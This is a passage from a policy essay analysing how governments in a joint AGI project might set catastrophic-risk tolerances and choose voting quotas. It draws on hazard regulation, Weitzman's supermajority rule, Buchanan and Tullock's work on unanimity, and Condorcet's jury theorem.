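A government that fears a rival will tolerate more risk, because waiting is also dangerous. Suppose the government in the earlier example, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 99, believes that if the project waits, a rival will build AGI first with a 5% chance of catastrophe, and that proceeding would remove this danger entirely. Its tolerance rises from 1% to (1 + 0.05 × 99)/100, or about 6%. The figures are invented, but they show that a fairly modest fear can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the project's progress only makes the rival hurry, the tolerance rises less and may even fall below 1%.

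This gives the project a reason to admit the countries its members fear. If those countries joined, and there were some assurance that they had no secret programs, every member could be more patient. Bostrom warns that an agreement to pause could make governments less patient if they suspect each other of cheating.

A government's risk tolerance also depends on its share of the benefits. If a full share of success is worth 1 to a government and a tenth of a share is worth 0.1, cutting its share to a tenth lowers its tolerance from 1% to about 0.1%, because it would still lose just as much in a catastrophe. In Forethought's proposal, votes depend on equity, so if profits did too, the country with the most votes would often also have the most reason to proceed. The leaders who cast the votes may also have private reasons to proceed. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as motives that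 could make individuals want AGI sooner than their own life expectancy would justify.

Concern for future people can raise or lower a government's risk tolerance, depending on what the alternative is. Jones recalculates the case of infinite consumption, giving much more weight to the future. With γ at 2 and no improvement in mortality, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what the government values. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. But the 91% figure compares having AI with never having it. If a cautious project would extend lives just as much after a short delay, the delay would barely affect people born in later centuries, while extinction would prevent them from being born at all. A government that cares about them and believes delay would help should have a very low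 tolerance.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching an AGI against the background risk of another existential catastrophe while the world waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also finds that actors who care only about their own survival should accept more risk. A cabinet thinking about its current voters is closer to such an actor than to one deciding for humanity as a whole.

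### Limits for other hazards

Regulators in other industries use far lower risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

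Those figures concern a single flight or a single person. Societal-risk criteria, which limit the chance that one event kills many people, are more relevant to an AGI project. Dutch nuclear regulation is especially strict about large accidents. It limits the probability of an accident with 10 deaths to 1 in 100,000 a year and lowers that limit a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, so the limit for 1,000 deaths is one in a billion. Extending the rule to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about 2 in 10²³ a year. Nobody designed the rule for that purpose, and no government could verify that a system met such a limit, so applying it to AGI would amount to a ban.

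The tolerance formula can explain most of the gap between these limits and Jones's or Bostrom's percentages. When American regulators set their nuclear goals, they compared nuclear power with coal, "the competing form of generating electricity", so the gain from accepting extra risk was small. Jones and Bostrom compare AGI with a world that never has it, so the gain is huge. If the real alternative is the same AGI after two more years of safety work, the nuclear comparison fits better than it first appears, because the project would also be taking extra risk for something it could get more safely.

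Hazard limits are also less scientific than their precision suggests. Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. For an event that kills 1,000 people, a probability above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable under British criteria for transporting dangerous substances, while the limit under Swiss criteria for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion a year. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000 between two rich, careful European countries. Because the criteria cover different activities, the gap doesn't show that the Swiss are that much more cautious about everything, but it does suggest that governments would not all name similar risk tolerances for AGI.

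### Whether AI can have numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit for AI. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm, for example by capping the increase in the chance that a terrorist obtains a biological weapon. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which developers must add safeguards or stop. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but they are only a proxy for it, since harm also depends on who has access to the system and how well society can defend itself.

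Risk thresholds are most useful when they are set before the results come in. A company that has finished an expensive system has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable, and a threshold chosen in advance makes that harder. Thresholds also let decision-makers compare different risks, such as a cyberattack and a pandemic, in a common unit, and they limit harm without requiring particular safety measures that may soon be obsolete. All of this would help a project whose members distrust each other. They could set their tolerances before anyone knew which country's preferred system would exceed them.

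A limit on risk is only as reliable as the risk estimate, and Koessler and colleagues consider estimates for AI highly unreliable. There are few past accidents to learn from, and experts don't understand well how the systems fail. Estimating the risk also requires combining companies' knowledge of what their systems can do with governments' intelligence about who might misuse them. In an international project, several governments would hold that intelligence, and some would be reluctant to share it. A developer that can't relax a firm limit may also be tempted to lower the estimate instead. If it may not exceed 1%, it can look for assumptions that produce 0.9%.

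Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for their decisions. Crossing a risk threshold could still have consequences, such as notifying a regulator that may veto the step. They think regulators should eventually set the limits, because companies do not bear most of the harm.

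Two years later, developers had mostly adopted the second half of this advice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers usually express their limits as capability thresholds but apply them inconsistently. Some stop when a system reaches a threshold, while others add safeguards. Many developers compare a new system with their own previous model or a competitor's, so the total risk can grow through a series of small increases, none of which looks alarming. Members of a joint project would have to rule out this gradual increase when they define their tolerances.

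*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, mainly because the developer promises to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without saying what that level is. The developer defends this by saying that the science of risk assessment is still immature. The paper counters that the company will operate with some tolerance anyway, so it should state its current one, ideally as a probability and a severity.

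Both sides have a point, and they are partly arguing about different things. A government can meaningfully say it would accept a 1% risk for a given gain, even if nobody can measure whether a particular system exceeds that level. Problems arise when members treat the measurement as precise. In Bostrom's model, safety tests can distinguish terrible systems from tolerable ones but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Members whose tolerances fell within that range would need another basis for deciding. They could at least translate their tolerances into capability thresholds with a generous margin, and vote on those.

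They would also have to agree on the period a risk tolerance covers. Koessler and colleagues note that a year fits the business cycle but may be too short for some harms, since building a biological weapon can take several years. Two governments that both accept a 1% risk have very different policies if one applies that limit to a decade and the other to each training run.

### What governments have committed to

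According to Koessler and colleagues, governments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit said they intended to identify thresholds at which AI's risks would be severe without mitigation. Sixteen companies promised at the same summit to set their own thresholds, but neither the governments nor the companies specified a probability in their commitments.

The European Union has gone further. According to Ziosi and colleagues, its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has developers apply criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin. The margin has to cover, among other things, capabilities that tests miss, improvements made after the assessment, and safeguards that users disable. Many developers' frameworks still lack such a margin. The code does not set the acceptable level of risk, and it allows estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", so a developer can follow it without stating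 a probability.

Other powers seem less willing to accept common rules at all. The United States, China and India did not join the European Union in the September 2026 request to explore a new international institution. A government may refuse to sign because it tolerates a large risk, but also because it thinks the risk is small or distrusts the institution, so a refusal alone does not show a higher risk tolerance. Similarly, a public that reports more worry about AI in opinion surveys may think the danger is greater, tolerate less of it, or both.

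The public record shows attitudes to AI and to regulation, but not the numbers a voting rule would need, so a project would have to ask governments for them. Asking each government for a percentage would probably produce bargaining positions. It might work better to ask about the parts of the formula, such as what the government expects to gain in the next year, what it fears from rivals and how much it thinks delay would help, because the answers would also show which disagreements more evidence could settle.

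### Why tolerances cannot be pooled

Investors with different attitudes to risk can often do better together than alone. In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), the economist Robert Wilson worked out how a group should divide an uncertain payoff. Members who are more willing to bear risk take larger shares, and if everyone agrees on the odds, the group behaves like one investor whose willingness to bear risk is the sum of the members'. Wilson measured that willingness as an amount of money rather than a probability.

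Suppose an investment has an average profit of $1 million and a standard deviation of $2.5 million. In the simplest version of the theory, an investor values it at the average profit minus the variance divided by twice the investor's risk tolerance. An investor with a risk tolerance of $1 million values it at about minus $2.1 million, and one with a risk tolerance of $3 million values it at slightly less than zero, so both refuse it. If the first takes a quarter of the investment and the second takes the rest, they act like one investor with a risk tolerance of $4 million, who values it at about $0.2 million, so they accept it and both are better off.

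Governments can't share the risk of extinction as they would a financial loss, because extinction can't be divided. A cautious government can't take a smaller share of it and leave the rest to a more risk-tolerant partner. Nine governments that each tolerate a 1% risk do not together tolerate 9%, and if their tolerances differ, no division of the risk will suit them all. The project has to choose one level of risk for every member, which is why the voting rule matters so much.

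A bold government could still offer a cautious one more of the profits, which would raise *B* and therefore its tolerance. This may settle small disagreements, but it gets expensive. A government with a loss of 99 and a gain of 1 would need its gain to rise to about 5.2 before it tolerated a 5% risk. Jones's ceiling also limits how far payments can raise tolerance. With γ at 2 and no improvement in mortality, even infinite consumption would not persuade people at American living standards to accept a risk above about 7%.

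People outside the project are in a worse position, because they would suffer the full catastrophe and have no vote to trade. For anyone who would gain nothing from success, *B* is zero, so their risk tolerance is zero too. The equity that Forethought would reserve for countries in good standing would help a little by giving some outsiders a reason to accept some risk. Future people can't negotiate for a share, although today's governments could hold one for them.

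This suggests a benchmark for adequate caution that counts everyone's gains and losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members make up a tenth of the people exposed, that success is worth 1 to each member and 0.1 to each outsider, and that a catastrophe means a loss of 99 for each person. The members alone would tolerate a 1% risk. Averaged over everybody, the gain is only 0.19 and the tolerance about 0.19%, so a project that served its members perfectly would take about five times too much risk. Under a stricter benchmark, the project would have to justify the risk to each outsider individually, without offsetting their losses against the members' gains, and the tolerance would be about 0.1%. This version fits the definition of adequate caution better, since the definition requires a justification to everyone exposed.

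## Unanimity, majority and supermajority when members agree on the risk

Suppose the project's members agree on a risk estimate, *p*, for a proposed training run and differ only in how much risk they tolerate. A government approves the run if its tolerance is at least *p*. If the rule requires *k* approvals, the member with the *k*-th highest tolerance decides the outcome, so its tolerance is the project's effective threshold. If that member approves, so does every member with a higher tolerance, which makes at least *k* votes. If it refuses, so does every member with a lower tolerance, which leaves at most *k* − 1.

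Take nine governments with one vote each and invented tolerances of 10%, 5%, 2%, 1%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

| Quota | Votes needed | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 of 9 | 1% |
| Two thirds | 6 of 9 | 0.5% |
| Three quarters | 7 of 9 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 of 9 | 0.1% |
| Unanimity | 9 of 9 | 0.01% |

In this example, unanimity is 100 times as strict as a simple majority, with the same members and evidence. Raising the quota from seven votes to eight changes nothing, but raising it from eight to nine makes the project ten times as cautious. Governments that negotiate over a quota without knowing each other's tolerances can't tell how much requiring one more vote will matter.

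At any quota, the threshold equals one member's tolerance. If the boldest government tolerated 50% instead of 10%, every figure in the table would stay the same. If the most cautious government withdrew, the threshold for the other eight would be 0.1% under unanimity and still 1% under majority rule. A new member can also change the majority threshold, because the number of votes needed grows with the membership. If a tenth government joined with a tolerance of 0.05%, a majority would take six votes and the threshold would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

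### When investment buys votes

With weighted voting, the votes are added up in the order of the same list, and the member whose votes first bring the total up to the quota sets the effective threshold.

Suppose the government with a 5% tolerance holds 52% of the votes, the share Forethought proposes for the United States, and the other eight hold 6% each. Under a simple majority, the effective threshold is 5%, because that government can pass or block any proposal by itself. A member with more than half of the votes always sets the threshold under this rule, whether its tolerance is high or low, and nobody knows which the United States would have.

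Raising the quota to two thirds of the votes lowers the threshold to 1% in this example, the same as under a simple majority of equal votes. But if only founders hold votes at first, the largest investor alone has more than two thirds, and the threshold rises back to 5%. Forethought's other version of the rule, under which six of the nine founders must also agree, would lower it from 5% to 0.5%, because the stricter of the two tests sets the threshold.

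### Weitzman's rule for geoengineering

The choice of quota depends on how much worse it is to take too much risk than too little. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, derives a quota from that comparison. His example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. It might cost only about $8 billion a year, so a medium-sized country could do it alone, and every other country would be affected. Weitzman calls this a "free-driver" problem because, without an agreement, the country that wants the most cooling chooses the level for everyone.

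Only a few governments can afford to develop AGI, but any one of them that did so alone would expose the others to the risk. If all nine governments in the example could train systems alone, the one that tolerates a 10% risk would set the level of risk for the other eight.

In Weitzman's model, each country has a preferred level of geoengineering. It suffers a loss of λ for each unit above that level and 1 − λ for each unit below it, where λ is between 0 and 1 and is the same for every country. Weitzman proves that the total loss, added up over the world's population, is smallest at the level chosen by a voting rule that requires a share λ of the votes to raise the level and 1 − λ to lower it. When λ is one half, this is the well-known result that majority voting selects the median voter's preference.

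A simple version of the argument applies to a project choosing its risk threshold. Let each unit of excess risk cost a member *b*, and each unit of excess caution cost it *a*. Now raise the threshold slightly. If a share *s* of the members wanted a higher threshold, each of them gains *a*, and each of the others loses *b*. The change reduces the total loss if

*s* × *a* > (1 − *s*) × *b*

which is the same as *s* > *b*/(*a* + *b*). The quota that minimises the total loss is therefore *b*/(*a* + *b*). If excess risk is four times as costly as excess caution, so that *b* = 4*a*, the quota is 80%. Among the nine governments that means eight votes and a threshold of 0.1%.

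Unanimity is hard to justify in this way. With nine members, *b* would have to be more than eight times *a*, and with 100 members, more than 99 times *a*.

Weitzman suggests requiring a three-quarters majority for geoengineering, which treats doing too much as three times as bad as doing too little. He admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary, and says a more cautious person might prefer four fifths and a less cautious one two thirds.

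If enforcing a scaling policy requires a supermajority, a minority can keep a run going. The second half of his rule would avoid this problem. Under it, if increasing geoengineering takes three quarters of the votes, one quarter should be enough to reduce it. Suppose the nine governments need six votes either to start a run or to stop one. They approve a run at an estimated risk of 0.4%, and new tests raise the estimate to 0.8%. They would not have approved the run at that level, but only four now want to stop, so it continues. To keep the threshold at 0.5% throughout, the project would have to let any four members stop a run.

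### Whether the rule survives an all-or-nothing catastrophe

Weitzman's countries can have slightly too much cooling, whereas a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. That difference turns out to matter less than one might expect, because the *probability* of catastrophe can still be slightly too high. As before, *B* is a government's gain from success, *L* its loss in a catastrophe and *t* its tolerance, *B*/(*B* + *L*). Approving a run is worth (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*, which rearranges to

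(*B* + *L*) × (*t* − *p*)

The value of a run to a government falls in a straight line as the risk rises, much as Weitzman assumes, but the slope is the same on both sides of the government's tolerance. The government therefore loses as much by approving a run whose risk is one percentage point above its limit as by refusing a run whose risk is one point below it. In Weitzman's terms, *a* equals *b*, so his formula gives a simple majority.

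Each government's risk tolerance already reflects how much worse it considers extinction than delay. A government that tolerates only a 0.1% risk does so because it considers the loss 999 times as large as the gain. Arguing that *b* must be far larger than *a* because extinction is so much worse than delay, and using this to justify a high quota, would count the size of the loss twice.

A second difficulty is that Weitzman assumes the slopes are the same for every country, which he calls a very strong assumption. Here the slope is *B* + *L*, which will differ between governments. A run benefits the members in total if its risk is below the average of their tolerances, weighted by *B* + *L*. Two calculations with the nine invented tolerances, neither of them Weitzman's, show how much the weights matter. If the governments would all lose the same amount in a catastrophe and differ only in what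 they hope to gain, a run is worthwhile in total up to a risk of about 2.3%. If they all hope for the same gain and differ only in the loss they fear, the limit is about 0.07%.

The first figure is higher than the majority's threshold of 1%, and the second is lower than the 0.1% that requiring eight votes out of nine would give. Each government would vote the same way in both cases, because a vote shows only whether its tolerance is above or below *p*, so no quota is right for both.

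The members could instead average their stated tolerances, but that would reward exaggeration. The average of the nine tolerances is about 2.2%, and it would jump to 6.6% if the boldest government claimed to tolerate 50%. Under a quota, the same false claim would achieve nothing, because that government is already above the threshold. A cautious government couldn't lower the threshold by claiming to be more cautious. Weitzman notes that rules of this kind resist manipulation even by groups of voters. This resistance is a good reason to use a quota, even though it is crude.

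Quadratic voting is meant to measure how much voters care. Members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs 1 unit and ten votes cost 100. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that it could in theory solve the main problems of existing systems, but concede that it may be too new or unusual for anyone to adopt soon. It also suits AGI poorly because what a government will pay depends on its wealth as well as its fears, so a poor country terrified of a training run could still lose to a rich one mildly in favour.

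A supermajority rule therefore needs a justification that the members' tolerances don't already include. One possible justification is that governments are more responsible for a disaster they cause than for a benefit they fail to provide. Weitzman's comparison with criminal trials, where convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, relies on a similar intuition. Another is that the members' tolerances may not account for people outside the project, who face the danger without sharing the gains. A high quota corrects for this only roughly, by giving power to cautious members whose preferences happen to be closer to the outsiders' interests.

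### Unanimity as consent

The best argument for unanimity is based on consent, not on adding up gains and losses. A training run exposes every member to the same danger, and no member can opt out. Unanimity means each government has at least agreed to the danger on its citizens' behalf, while any lower quota allows some governments to impose it on others.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed a general version of this argument in their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they consider a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions the group will face. He expects two kinds of cost. *External costs* are the harm that other people's decisions will do to him. They are highest if anyone can act for the whole group, fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, because he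 can then block anything that would harm him. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply as the quota approaches unanimity. He should choose the quota that minimizes the sum of the two.

Buchanan and Tullock expect an individual to insist on something close to unanimity for decisions that could do him severe damage. Under any lower quota, the harm he expects from other people's decisions stays high, and he may prefer no collective action at all to a rule that leaves him exposed. They give the example of towns that require nearly all the neighbours to agree to a change in the permitted use of a plot of land. Training a dangerous system seems to be a decision of this kind. But without a joint project, a rival may train the system anyway, so a cautious government might accept a lower quota to gain some influence over the risk.

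The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, argues that decision costs are the only rational reason to accept less than unanimity. A person can expect to vote many times, sometimes winning and sometimes losing. If he gains more from quicker decisions than he loses from being in the minority, he does better overall under a majority rule, so everyone might agree to one.

This reasoning is much weaker for catastrophic risks. A government that loses a vote on a budget can win the next one, but there is no next vote after a training run that ends in extinction. The argument also assumes that people don't know which side they will usually be on, and governments would probably have some idea. The one that tolerates 0.01% could foresee that under majority rule it would lose nearly every close vote, always to governments that tolerate more risk. Weitzman suggests choosing the quota well before anyone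 wants to use the technology, while the parties are still uncertain about their interests. Given how quickly AI is advancing, much of that uncertainty may be gone by the time an AGI project chooses its quota.

The usual reply is that a veto also does harm. If AGI would bring medical advances, some people will die while the project waits for its most cautious member, and they have not consented to the delay. Unanimity also lets one government out of nine override the other eight, even if it represents a small fraction of their combined population. Adding a member can only lower the risk threshold or leave it unchanged, and a single member with a tolerance of zero would stop the project permanently.

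This reply is weaker while safety work is quickly reducing the risk, because a veto that makes the project wait may then help even the members who resent it. The reply is also more convincing against giving every member a veto than against setting a high quota. If approval required eight votes out of nine, one government with a very unusual risk tolerance could not stop the project, and the threshold in the example would still be only 0.1%.

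Unanimity also falls short of its ideal, which is that everyone exposed to the risk consents to it. It requires the consent of only nine governments, and most of the people at risk live outside the member states. A government may also approve a risk that its own citizens would reject. These are reasons to doubt that unanimity ensures enough caution, but they don't favour a majority rule, which requires even less consent.

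### What international bodies do

Posner and Sykes survey the main voting systems of international organisations and find all of them unsatisfactory. They attribute this more to an intellectual difficulty than to the great powers or the weakness of international law. In their view, nobody has found a rule that both allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests. Their analysis resembles Buchanan and Tullock's. In a passage that Forethought quotes, they explain that a higher quota raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers "exploitation costs", because a coalition can outvote fewer states.

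They also expect groups of similar states to adopt lower quotas, since members who want the same things have less to fear from each other. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal are all fairly rich democracies, so they might settle for a majority or a modest supermajority. But Dutch, British and Swiss limits for other hazards differ widely, which suggests that similar countries may still disagree over extinction risk.

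International organisations tend to require the most agreement where the stakes are highest. According to Forethought, about 45% of the organisations in one large dataset used majority voting after the Second World War, 35% used unanimity and 20% used weighted votes. It also reports that organisations concerned with security were more likely to use unanimity. NATO decides unanimously. The Council of the European Union decides many questions by a qualified majority but keeps unanimity for security and tax. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, requires unanimity in its council to distribute the benefits from mining.

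These precedents give some support to a high quota for AGI, although states chose these rules to protect their sovereignty and money, not to find the right level of catastrophic risk. States may also prefer unanimity because nobody can force them to obey a vote they have lost. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* presents a model in which no outside authority enforces decisions, and finds unanimity optimal under a wide range of conditions. An outvoted member may threaten to leave, and Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans find that treaties more often include a right to leave when the organisation decides by majority or weighted votes.

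Almost all international organisations have official voting rules, but many often decide by consensus (Lockwood Payton 2010). An AGI project might do the same, and it would then accept less risk in practice than its treaty implied. But a majority that had always sought consensus could still call a vote if it became impatient enough, so the habit could disappear when it mattered most.

Forethought summarises a survey of about 1,000 delegates to international organisations, who considered organisations with consensus rules worse at solving problems. Critics of the World Trade Organization blamed its consensus rule for slow trade negotiations. Gould (2016) quotes others who replied that without the rule the organisation might be more efficient but could lose its legitimacy, one of its greatest assets.

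### The price of a veto

Deals between governments can also change the effective threshold without changing anyone's tolerance. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, explains why agreement is difficult even when everyone could gain from it. Each party hides how much it wants the deal to get a larger share of the benefits. This problem is worst under unanimity, because the group cannot act without every member's consent, so the most stubborn members receive the largest rewards.

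If each of the nine governments in the earlier example values its gain from a successful run at 1 unit, their tolerances differ only because they fear different losses. At an agreed risk of 0.05%, eight governments would approve the run, and together they would expect to be about 6.8 units better off. The ninth, which tolerates 0.01%, would expect to be 4 units worse off. If the eight pay it between 4 and 6.8 units, all nine can expect to gain. At a risk of 0.1% no such deal exists, because the ninth would need 9 units and the others would gain only about 5.5. Side payments therefore raise the highest risk that all nine would accept from 0.01% to about 0.07%, the same figure as in the earlier calculation of total gains and losses. *The Rule of Unanimity* makes the general point that a proposal can win everyone's consent when the winners can compensate the losers and still gain.

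If the governments instead fear the same loss but hope for different gains, side payments could raise the threshold to about 2.3%. Unanimity with side payments would then allow more risk than a simple majority without them. Whether unanimity is the more cautious rule therefore depends partly on whether members can sell their consent.

Payments can also make a majority more cautious. If the risk is 0.8% and the governments again expect equal gains, five of the nine would approve the run, so it would pass. The two that tolerate 1% would each gain only 0.2 units, while the most cautious government would lose 79. That government could block the run by paying one of the two a little over 0.2 units to vote no. If bargaining were free and every government could pay whatever a decision was worth to it, the project would reach the same threshold under any quota, and the quota would determine only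 who paid whom.

Neither condition is realistic, so the quota still matters. A government can't spend more money than it has, however highly it values survival. Under majority rule, a cautious government has to pay to prevent a danger, whereas under unanimity the bold governments have to pay to create it. Unanimity seems fairer, and it is also safer when the cautious members are poor.

Bargaining also gives members reasons to lie about their risk tolerance. In the example with a 0.05% risk, the ninth government could accept 4 units. If it claims to tolerate only 0.0075%, a payment of about 5.7 units seems fair, and the others can still afford it. If it claims 0.005%, it appears to need 9 units and the deal fails, although everyone could have gained. Under majority rule, members near the threshold can profit by overstating their tolerance. A government that tolerates 1% but claims to tolerate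 5% can ask for more than 0.8 units, instead of 0.2, to vote against the run with a 0.8% risk. Without payments, neither government would gain by misrepresenting its tolerance in a single vote.

A slightly lower quota reduces this problem, but by less than it seems to. The same chapter observes that 80% of a group's members are much easier to win over than all of them, because a member who asks for too much can be replaced by another. This works only if more members accept the risk than the quota requires. When the risk is 0.05% and the project needs eight votes out of nine, the most cautious government will refuse anyway, so each of the other eight still has a veto. With a quota of six, two of those eight votes are spare, and a member that demands too much for its vote is likely to get nothing.

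### When compensation buys off caution

Eldar (2008), in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*, distinguishes good vote trades from bad ones. Governments trade votes on matters from tariffs to the use of force, in return for money, other benefits or votes on other matters. In what Eldar calls a *preference-decision*, each government may pursue its own interests, and trading can improve the result by letting those who care most prevail. In what he calls a *judgment-decision*, governments have a duty to consider what is best for everyone. Buying votes can then harm the people the decision was meant to protect, unless it persuades selfish governments to support something better than they would have chosen.

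A vote on an agreed risk is partly a preference-decision and partly a decision of judgment. If only the members were exposed, it would be close to a preference-decision, and a government that accepted compensation for its citizens would show how much risk they would take for a given benefit. But the payment covers only the losses of the cautious government that sells its veto. People outside the project get nothing, and they lose any protection the veto gave them. For them the decision is one of judgment, and satisfying all nine governments doesn't justify it. If the members also disagreed about the risk estimate, paying a government to vote yes could hide a warning that the others needed to hear.

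How a government's price changes with the risk gives some indication of whether it is asking only for compensation for that risk. In the example with equal gains, the government that tolerates 0.01% would need 1 unit to accept a risk of 0.02%, 4 units for 0.05% and 9 units for 0.1%. If it asks for about the same amount at all three levels, it is probably charging for its position in the vote. This test is far from conclusive, because a clever negotiator can exaggerate every price and still ask for more as the risk rises.

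It also matters who receives the payment. A larger share of AGI's economic benefits could raise the tolerance of the citizens who bear the risk, at least if their government distributes it, but a favour to a minister would not. Eldar also counts a threat to withdraw aid as vote-buying. A poor member that gives in to such a threat does so because it depends on the aid, so its vote does not show how much risk it tolerates. Eldar thinks publicity can deter some harmful deals by damaging the reputations of those involved, so a project could require members to disclose any payment connected with a vote.

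Vote trading is especially risky in these decisions. Suppose two governments each want a different training run, each would reject the other's run as too dangerous, and neither run can be approved without both votes. If they agree to support each other, the project carries out both runs, and everyone faces the combined risk of two runs that would each have been voted down without the trade. Eldar shows that vote trading can produce good compromises when it helps governments act for the common good, but in this case each government gets its run by adding to everyone's danger.

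A cautious government could ask for safety instead of money. If the proposed run carries a 0.05% risk, the government might offer its vote in return for further testing or tighter security that brought the estimate down to 0.01%. Its own tolerance would stay the same, and people outside the project would also benefit. The bold members would accept the delay and bear the cost of the extra work, and they could check before the vote whether the measures had reduced the risk. This bargain is possible only while effective safety measures remain to be added, and members would have to agree on how much each one had helped.

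## Voting when members may misjudge the risk

Governments that tolerate the same amount of risk can still disagree about a training run, because any of them may misread the evidence. Suppose that all nine members now share one risk tolerance, and that a proposed system is either safe or unsafe, where unsafe means that proceeding would end in catastrophe. Each member examines the system, reaches a conclusion that may be wrong, and votes on whether to proceed. The project has to decide how many yes votes to require.

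The basic result is Condorcet's *jury theorem*, published in 1785. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses, the more likely most of them are to come up "correct".

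The theorem concerns how often the majority is right, but an AGI project must also consider which mistake it makes. The table assumes nine independent members who are each right 70% of the time, whether the system is safe or unsafe. The 70% is invented, and the other figures follow from it.

| Votes needed | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 9.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 2.5% |
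| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.43% |
| 8 of 9 | 20% | 0.04% |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | 0.002% |

A simple majority approves about one in ten unsafe systems, compared with three in ten for a single member deciding alone. Requiring unanimity reduces this to about one in 50,000, but also blocks 96% of safe systems.

### The best quota when one mistake is worse

Each vote changes the odds that the system is safe. A member who is right 70% of the time is 7/3 times as likely to approve a safe system as an unsafe one, so a yes vote multiplies the odds by 7/3 and a no vote divides them by 7/3. A yes and a no cancel out, and only the margin between them matters. If *k* of *n* members vote yes and each is right with probability *q*, the margin is 2*k* − *n*, and the votes together multiply the odds by

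(*q*/(1 − *q*))^(2*k* − *n*)

Wrongly proceeding costs *L*, the loss from a catastrophe, and wrongly stopping costs *B*, the gain from success. The project should proceed if the odds that the system is safe are at least *L*/*B*. Let *C* be *L*/*B* multiplied by the odds, before anyone votes, that the system is unsafe. The project should then proceed if the expression above is at least *C*, and taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient number of votes:

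*k* ≥ (*n* + ln *C* / ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))) / 2

If nine members are each right 70% of the time, the project needs six yes votes when *C* is 10, eight when it is 100 and nine when it is 1,000. When *C* is 10,000, even a unanimous vote is not enough, because nine yes votes multiply the odds by only about 2,050.

For example, suppose the members all tolerate a 1% risk, so that *L*/*B* is 99, and initially think the system has a 10% chance of being unsafe (odds of 1 to 9). *C* is then 11, and six votes are enough. If exactly six members vote yes, the chance that the system is unsafe falls from 10% to about 0.9%. With only five yes votes, it would be about 4.5%, well above the 1% they tolerate.

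This justifies a high quota, which was not justified when the members agreed on the risk, because their votes already reflected how much they feared a catastrophe. Here each member votes according to what it found, so the caution comes from the quota.

But members have to vote that way, which may not come naturally to a government. Suppose each member instead votes on whether its own evidence is enough to approve the run. A single favourable finding lowers the risk from 10% to about 4.5%, which is still above 1%, so every member votes no, whatever it found. The project would stop even if all nine findings were favourable, which together would put the risk at about 0.005%. The project should therefore ask each member whether its own evidence points towards safety, not whether that evidence alone is enough to approve the run.

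Better evidence also improves decisions more than a higher quota does. If the members were right 90% of the time instead of 70%, seven votes would be enough even with *C* at 10,000. The project would approve 95% of safe systems and about 0.0003% of unsafe ones, and both rates are better than under unanimity with members who are right 70% of the time. A government worried about lax decisions might therefore gain more by insisting on better tests than on a veto.

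Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derive the best rule for committees whose members may differ in reliability. The formula above is the special case in which all members are equally reliable. If members differ in reliability but each is as good at recognising safe systems as unsafe ones, the best rule gives a member who is right with probability *q* a voting weight of ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). A member who is right 90% of the time should have about 2.6 times the weight of one who is right 70% of the time, and a member who does no better than chance should have none.

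That calculation does not include investment. Forethought would give the United States 52% of the votes. If the other eight founders are each right 70% of the time, the United States would have to be right about 99.9% of the time for its accuracy to justify more than half of the votes. It probably has better information than most of its allies, since it has the leading developers and large intelligence agencies, but nobody is that good at judging whether a new AI system is safe, so a 52% share needs some other justification.

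Any yes-or-no vote also discards information about how confident members are. A member who is almost certain casts the same vote as one who is barely persuaded, so no quota or set of weights can do as well as a rule that uses their confidence. Pooling numerical estimates would keep that information, and a technical board would be well suited to do it.

### When the members share their evidence

The calculations so far assume that members make mistakes independently, but in a joint project they often would not. A secret ballot prevents one member's vote from influencing another's, but it doesn't solve this problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who have seen the same evidence tend to be right or wrong together. Sharing a method or a set of assumptions has the same effect.

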